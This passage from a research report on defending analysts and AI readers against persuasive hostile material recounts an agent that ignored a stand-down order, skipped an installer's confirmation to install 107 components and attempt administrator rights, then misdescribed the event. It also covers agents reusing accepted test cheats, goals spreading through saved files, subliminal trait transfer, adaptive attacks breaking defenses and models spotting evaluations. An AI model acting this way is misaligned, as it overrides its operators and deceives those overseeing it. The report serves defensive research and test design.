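Handing the work to a new agent also helped. Vaid gave some agents a second problem with an empty record. When the same conversation continued, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent.

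But notes can carry an idea too. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes agents that spread goals to one another through open persuasion and wrote files that preserved those goals after their conversations were cleared. A team that starts a fresh AI reader should therefore also check what the previous one saved. The goals did not spread to agents that had received an explicit warning about them.

Vaid's results may not apply to every model or task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and a teammate's cheat gave the model a working method as well as a sign of approval. The experiments show how similarly copies of a model can react to the same record, but they don't measure how often a letter would mislead them.

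### The 107 unauthorized components

Influence without an attacker has also occurred outside experiments. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a University of Cincinnati laboratory that used six AI agents in its daily work. The main agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, could run any command on its computer. A second agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, reviewed the main agent's work.

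The laboratory's director asked both agents about a new software tool. The main agent recommended installing it immediately. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had examined the tool's security or shown a need for it, and the director agreed to wait. The main agent acknowledged an order to stand down.

Six hours later the director forwarded a social-media thread about the tool for discussion. The thread was written for human developers. It praised the tool, included installation commands and called its adoption urgent. The director asked if the agent had any insights that day, and the agent presented the tool as the solution to a problem it had found in the laboratory's setup. The director replied "continué," meaning that the agent should keep talking. The agent answered that it would install the tool with the director's approval, and began without waiting for a reply.

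The installer paused for confirmation, so the agent ran it again with an option that skipped that step. The second run installed 107 components and overwrote the list of the agent's 17 original skills. The agent then installed a package system-wide and tried to run a command with administrator rights, but the system blocked it. Twelve minutes after the exchange began, the director noticed and told the agent to stop.

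The thread may not have caused any of this. Getting the tool was already one of the agent's goals before it read the thread, its instructions were both to ask first and to be resourceful before asking, and no software enforced the order to stand down. Cuadros and Maiga say these factors can't be separated from one case, but note that the agent had done nothing comparable in about two weeks with the same access.

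A plan fixed before reading would probably have prevented the installation, because a request for insights doesn't require installing anything. A software rule blocking the tool would also have worked, and Cuadros and Maiga recommend turning refusals into such rules. The order to stand down was only more text in the agent's context, and the agent could give the thread more weight.

The reviewing agent found and removed the system-wide package the next day. It was a different model that hadn't seen the thread, and it inspected the computer itself instead of relying on the main agent's account. This was useful because the main agent had described the event as an installation that failed because a component was missing. But the reviewer missed the 107 components and the damaged list, which were found only in a detailed examination days later.

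### Training on quarantined material

Text can also influence a model through training. Research on subliminal learning suggests that removing everything that looks hostile from old cases isn't enough to make them safe for training the next AI reader if another AI model wrote the material.

Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarizes the method. For example, the researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982." They then train a student model on these numbers, which don't mention cats. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes says cats, as the teacher does.

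According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the researchers' filter removed 23 to 38 percent of the numbers for having the wrong format, and traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning. A Nature Asia summary notes that the teacher and student were based on the same model, such as GPT-4.1, and that the traits were simple.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) used stricter filters than earlier studies, removing references to the trait with both fixed rules and an AI judge, and still found the effect in all eight new tasks it tested. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a teacher model that preferred tigers had to reword ordinary text while preserving its meaning, and the student model still acquired the preference.

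Rewording doesn't reliably remove a trait either. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that student models often acquired the trait from paraphrased data. A modified training procedure worked more consistently and kept much of the useful learning. The study of eight tasks also proposes a method for detecting and preventing the transfer. These defenses act on how a model learns from the data rather than on what a reader can see in it.

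Testing the trained model also has limits, because a tester has to know what to look for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student model may acquire a trait related to the teacher's rather than the same trait. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), some students of a teacher that favored ravens became more likely to choose snails and slightly less likely to choose ravens, so testing only their preference for ravens would have missed the shift toward snails.

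Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* cites another study that found the effect only with this kind of training, but regards that as part of the explanation. Either way, the effect remains a concern for a team that uses LoRA.

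The letter itself is probably a minor risk to the security team, since the experiments trained students on many outputs from one teacher. The summaries and verdicts that the team's AI reader wrote after reading hostile letters are closer to what the experiments tested. The next reader may well be based on the same model, and the teachers often got their traits from text in their prompts, which is also where the reader receives a letter. Nobody has shown that a letter's influence passes on this way. Until someone tests it, the team can keep these outputs out of its training data, along with anything written by an untrusted AI that may share a base model with its own.

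## How containment against persuasion could be tested

Most of the experiments described so far tested one defense in one setting, with their own texts and measures of success, so a laboratory can't use them to judge whether a warden would protect its analysts better than a fixed form. To find out, the laboratory could give the same artifacts to many readers under different quarantine rules and count the failures.

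### Evaluations that come close

The warden experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues comes closest to such a test. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods, and made half of the assistants honest so that participants would be less likely to assume every assistant was manipulative. But with human participants, they tested only one defense, against an adversary whose instructions didn't mention that defense, and they didn't check whether any influence lasted.

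At Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues measured actions as well as beliefs, for example by asking participants to sign a petition or invest part of their bonus. In the health experiments, the conditions differed significantly in their effect on beliefs but not on actions. These studies measured the model's influence but didn't test a defense against it.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface that labels manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during a conversation. Among 488 people, those given the labels shifted 78 percent less toward the AI's goal. But every participant talked to an AI with a harmful hidden goal, so the experiment couldn't show whether the labels would also turn people against an honest adviser.

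### What counts as a failure

The laboratory should define failure as something it can observe. For the security team's file and letter, the measures might be:

| Failure | What the laboratory records |
|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | The analyst releases an unsafe program or holds a safe one |
| Request to relax the quarantine | She asks for a network connection or permission to skip a test |
| Action outside the task | She writes to the sender, or an AI reader uses a tool the task doesn't require |
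| Hostile content passed on | Her report repeats a false claim from the letter as a finding |
| Changed belief weeks later | She still accepts a general claim from the letter, such as that unsigned updates are usually safe |

An analyst may have a good reason to ask for a network connection, so the laboratory has to compare how often analysts ask for one when reading manipulative letters and when reading honest ones. To measure how much of a letter's influence an analyst's report passes on, the laboratory can give the report to a colleague who hasn't seen the letter and ask for a verdict.

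A text can change what people believe without changing what they tell others. When Costello and colleagues had a model promote conspiracy theories, belief rose, but the conversations had little effect on participants' mock social media posts. A laboratory that read only its analysts' reports could miss a similar change in their beliefs.

The delayed measure matters because a belief an analyst picks up from one letter can affect the verdict on the next file. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) followed up after 14 to 16 days and found that the changes in moral values had lasted among the 47 participants, out of 53, who returned. In a side experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot that presented social media favorably moved opinions by 0.17 standard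 deviations (a unit based on how widely people's opinions vary), and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

### Cases with a known answer

The laboratory should write the test programs itself so that it knows the correct verdict for each one. It could write two versions of a program, a safe one that checks the digital signature of every update and an unsafe one that runs whatever a server sends. The unsafe version can't hurt anyone if the only server it can reach belongs to the laboratory.

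An honest letter describes the safe version accurately. For the unsafe version, a human or AI persuader writes a letter with the hidden goal of getting that version released. The two letters should match in length, subject and number of claims, so that readers can't use these to tell them apart. A pilot can show whether the persuader's letters are subtle enough. In the pilot for *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, the AI was often so obviously manipulative that people noticed without help, and the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment.

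A test could give each reader eight cases to judge, with one hostile case placed at random among seven honest ones. A reader who holds every case would be right about the hostile one but wrong about the other seven, so blanket suspicion would score poorly. Including only one hostile case also prevents readers from becoming warier after they catch one.

The test also needs a control group that judges the same programs but reads letters about an irrelevant topic. Velez and colleagues similarly had their control group chat about autumn. If 20 percent of the control group and 50 percent of those who read the hostile letter release the unsafe program, the letter accounts for 30 of those 50 percentage points and ordinary mistakes account for the other 20.

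### Six ways to handle the same letter

The laboratory assigns readers at random to one of six arms, as researchers call the groups in an experiment:

| Arm | What happens to the letter | What the arm tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | The analyst reads all of it | The failure rate without a defense |
| Paraphrase | An AI model rewords it plainly | Whether the wording persuades |
| Fixed form | The analyst sees only the type of request, dates and a list of claims | Whether leaving out the argument helps |
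| Judgment first | She examines the program and records a verdict before reading | Whether the order of information matters, as in linear sequential unmasking |
| Separated roles | One person reads the letter and another decides about the program | Whether the decision is safer without exposure |
| Second reader | A warden reads along and sends the analyst private warnings | Whether specific warnings help |

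Some of these comparisons could mislead. Recording a judgment first takes extra time, so every arm should get the same total time. Separating the roles requires two people for each verdict, and two people may make fewer mistakes than one even if both read the letter. The laboratory could check this by adding some pairs in which both people read it.

The paraphrase and the form also depend on a model that has read the hostile letter. The laboratory should save the model's output so it can tell whether a failure began with the model or with the analyst.

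### Blinding and preregistration

Analysts shouldn't know how many cases are hostile or what the other arms receive. The people who score the reports shouldn't know which arm a report came from or whether its letter was hostile, because that knowledge might lead them to read more into an ambiguous sentence. The blinding can't be complete, because an analyst will notice that she has a form instead of a letter.

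AI readers can also pick up clues from their surroundings. Contrast Security's *Contaminated by Design* describes a test in which three AI reviewers correctly reported a serious software flaw, but their coordinating agent overruled them and left it unfixed. The agent had concluded that the flaw was deliberate because its working directory was named "vulnfactory," after the company's vulnerability research project. The researchers discovered this only by reading the agent's record of its reasoning. After they renamed the directory "work," the agents fixed the flaws. This is one company's account of one experiment, but neutral names are an easy precaution.

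The laboratory should preregister its main measures so that researchers can't choose the most flattering result afterwards. Comparing five defenses with the full text on five kinds of failure takes 25 tests. If no defense had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5 percent level would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72 percent. Good candidates for the main measures are how often analysts release unsafe programs and how often they hold safe ones, because together they show whether a defense improves judgment or only makes analysts more suspicious.

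### Persuaders who know the defense

The persuaders should know which defense they face and have a chance to practice against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defenses for language models and broke them all, although almost no attacks had succeeded in the original tests of most of these defenses.

Each arm therefore needs its own letters. A letter written to impress someone who reads all ten pages may be less persuasive in a form, but a persuader who knows about the form can focus on the list of claims. If every arm used letters written to be read in full, the form would look safer than it is.

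The laboratory could give each persuader a description of the defense and let them try a hundred drafts on practice readers, telling them after each draft whether it worked. The persuader would then submit a final letter for readers who took no part in the practice. The laboratory should report the number of practice drafts along with the failure rate, since a defense that holds against a hundred drafts may fail against ten thousand.

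AI models could serve as inexpensive practice readers, but a persuader that practices on them can learn tactics that don't work on people. Moore and colleagues tested a deliberately naive persuader on two kinds of simulated reader. An ordinary language model moved 7.6 points toward the persuader's position, while a simulation with an explicit record of its beliefs moved 6.9 points away. The choice of simulation also changed which leading models ranked as the best persuaders. At least the last rounds of practice should therefore involve people.

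### How many readers the test needs

The number of readers depends on how large an improvement the laboratory wants to detect. *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives this formula for comparing two rates:

n = [a·√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + b·√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *n* is the number of readers in each arm, *p₁* and *p₂* are the failure rates without and with the defense, and *p̄* is their average. The usual values, *a* = 1.96 and *b* = 0.842, give the test a 5 percent chance of showing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80 percent chance of detecting the expected difference if it is real (the power).

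The warden reduced manipulation from about 65 to 30 percent. To detect a fall of that size, the test needs

(1.384 + 0.557)² / 0.35² ≈ 31

readers in each arm. If trained analysts fail only 5 percent of the time and a defense halves that rate, the test needs about 900. Comparing five defenses with the full text calls for a stricter standard, and dividing the 5 percent among them allows 1 percent for each:

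| Failure rate without and with the defense | Readers per arm, 5% level | Readers per arm, 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 65% and 30% | 31 | 47 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 | 297 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 906 | 1,348 |

At the stricter standard, six arms would need 282 people to detect the largest effect and 8,088 to detect the smallest, and few laboratories could recruit 8,000 malware analysts. Letting persuaders adapt also reduces the number needed, because a good defense is easier to distinguish from a bad one when the letters succeed more often.

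A laboratory has to recruit extra people because some won't return for the follow-up. Velez and colleagues assigned 3,160 people to a group, and 2,566 of them (81 percent) completed the final survey. At that rate, a laboratory that wants 906 answers per arm has to recruit about 1,116 people per arm.

When a test measures belief on a scale, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* explains that halving the expected effect quadruples the required sample. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes about 63 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 393. A small test that finds no lasting change in belief may therefore have missed a modest one.

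The formulas also assume that the readings are independent. If 900 people read the same three hostile letters, the laboratory learns a lot about those letters but little about how readers would respond to a new one, so it needs many letters from several persuaders.

### No failures in 300 readings

A defense might produce no failures at all. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, show how to calculate the highest failure rate still compatible with such a result. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of *n* readings without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the upper bound of a 95 percent confidence interval:

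r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 readings without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent. The laboratory would need 2,995 such readings to lower it to 0.1 percent. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from limited data that a treatment is harmless, and the same caution applies here. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and how long they followed their patients. If nobody questioned the readers again, the laboratory cannot learn anything about their lasting beliefs from 300 correct verdicts.

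With AI readers, a laboratory can learn more from each letter by having the same model read it thousands of times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. They estimated how likely each query was to make a model misbehave and found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows.

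Suppose the worst of 100 letters misleads the model in 0.1 percent of readings, and the worst of 1,000 letters does so in 1 percent. Under the pattern Jones and colleagues found, the logarithm of the worst letter's success rate shrinks by the same fraction, here one third, each time the number of letters grows tenfold. The worst of 10,000 letters would then succeed about 5 percent of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 13 percent.

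In tests that used 900 queries to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasting method assumes that later letters come from the same source as the tested ones, so it doesn't cover a persuader who learns and improves. It also can't be used with human readers.

### Persuaders more capable than those in the test

A laboratory can test its defenses only against the persuaders it has. To estimate what a stronger one might do, it could test a series of increasingly capable AI persuaders, plot the reader's success at resisting them against the gap in ability between persuader and reader, and extrapolate to larger gaps.

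Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried this with language models in four games. In each game, one model acted as a guard and another tried to deceive or evade it. They gave the models Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, for their skill in each role. If the guard's score is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

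Equal scores give 50 percent, and a guard 400 points behind wins about 9 percent of the time.

The relationship between these scores and ratings of general ability varied from game to game. In debates, judges' scores rose with ability while debaters' scores stayed flat. When one model hid malicious behavior in code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because more capable attackers more often produced code that worked. Results from one kind of task therefore can't predict how a reader will do on another.

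The forecast is also very sensitive to the slope of the line. Suppose a reader gives the right verdict 80 percent of the time against a persuader of equal general ability. The table shows what happens as the persuader becomes more capable, depending on how much 100 points of general ability add to its score as a persuader:

| Gain in persuasion score per 100 points of ability | Reader correct at a gap of 100 | Reader correct at a gap of 400 |
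|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 78% | 69% |
| 100 points | 69% | 29% |

At a gap of 400, the two cases lead to opposite decisions about whether to use the defense. A laboratory is more likely to be able to test a gap of 100, but there the cases differ by only about eight points, and telling them apart would take more than 400 readings of each kind.

Extending the line also assumes that it stays straight. Engels and colleagues expect skill at a task to level off once a model has mastered it, so the line could overstate the danger. It could also understate it if a more capable system discovers a tactic that none of the tested persuaders used. General ability is also an imperfect guide to persuasiveness. In the political experiments, special training and selection made one small model about as persuasive as a much larger one.

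### Tests that look like tests

Some malware stays inactive in a sandbox, and an AI system that recognizes a test might likewise behave well until the test is over. This problem arises with artifacts that respond to their reader, such as an untrusted AI in conversation. A finished letter can't adapt to a test, because its words stay the same. An AI used as the reader can also distort the results, because it may be more careful in a test than at work.

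*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use when asked. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model from each of the three leading developers performed best in its family. The study did not measure whether models make this distinction unprompted or act on it.

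The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others, but the study found no systematic effect of such suspicions on outcomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behavior. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

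A laboratory can make its test harder to recognize by mixing the cases into ordinary work, with real file names and the usual tools. It could also check whether the AI's failure rate differs when its reasoning mentions a test. A large difference would suggest that the AI behaves differently when it suspects a test, but a small one would be only weak evidence that it doesn't, because the AI can recognize a test without mentioning it.

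Laboratory results can also overstate a risk if the dangerous situation seldom occurs in real life. In their main experiment, Velez and colleagues gave some people a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued the point. The persuasive chatbot had few chances to make its hidden arguments, and 40 percent of the people who used it never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

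This is reassuring about ordinary chatbot use but much less so about quarantine. An analyst's job is to read suspect material, so a persuader doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up.

### Consent, debriefing and lasting beliefs

The test deceives people, and some of them may keep a false belief afterward. It is worthless if readers know in advance which letters are hostile, so they have to consent without knowing every detail. In the consent form for *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of AI advisers with hidden incentives, the researchers warned participants about mildly persuasive language and told them that they could stop at any time and that the researchers would explain more at the end.

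Consent is more difficult when the readers are the laboratory's own employees, who may not feel free to refuse. The laboratory could ask for volunteers and keep individual results from their managers. To put test cases into the normal workload, it can ask readers to consent to a whole testing period without telling them when the cases will appear.

Readers should learn the truth afterwards and have a chance to withdraw their data, as they did in the warden experiment. Akbulut and colleagues explained their deception in a video and a text, then required a quiz to check that people had understood. Costello and colleagues went further and had an AI refute the false claims, which brought belief below its starting level.

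Refuting one claim may not undo all the influence. In the same research, conversations that promoted one conspiracy theory also raised belief in others they hadn't mentioned. The laboratory should therefore measure beliefs again after the debriefing, including beliefs about related subjects, and offer further correction to anyone who needs it. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* repeated its measurement of a choice after the debriefing by asking people again whether they wanted their book or cash.

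If the laboratory corrects a false belief on the same day, the follow-up several weeks later can't measure how long the belief would have lasted, but if it waits, people may act on the belief in the meantime. It can avoid most of this harm by using invented companies and products, as Akbulut and colleagues did with their investment funds and supplements. A general belief, such as that unsigned updates are safe, could affect an analyst's real work, so the laboratory should correct it immediately, even though it can then measure only what remains after the correction.

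A test with adaptive persuaders also produces letters that have misled trained readers. The laboratory should keep these letters in quarantine and publish its methods and failure rates without them. Others can repeat the test by having new persuaders write new letters, which would also show whether the result depended on the original ones.
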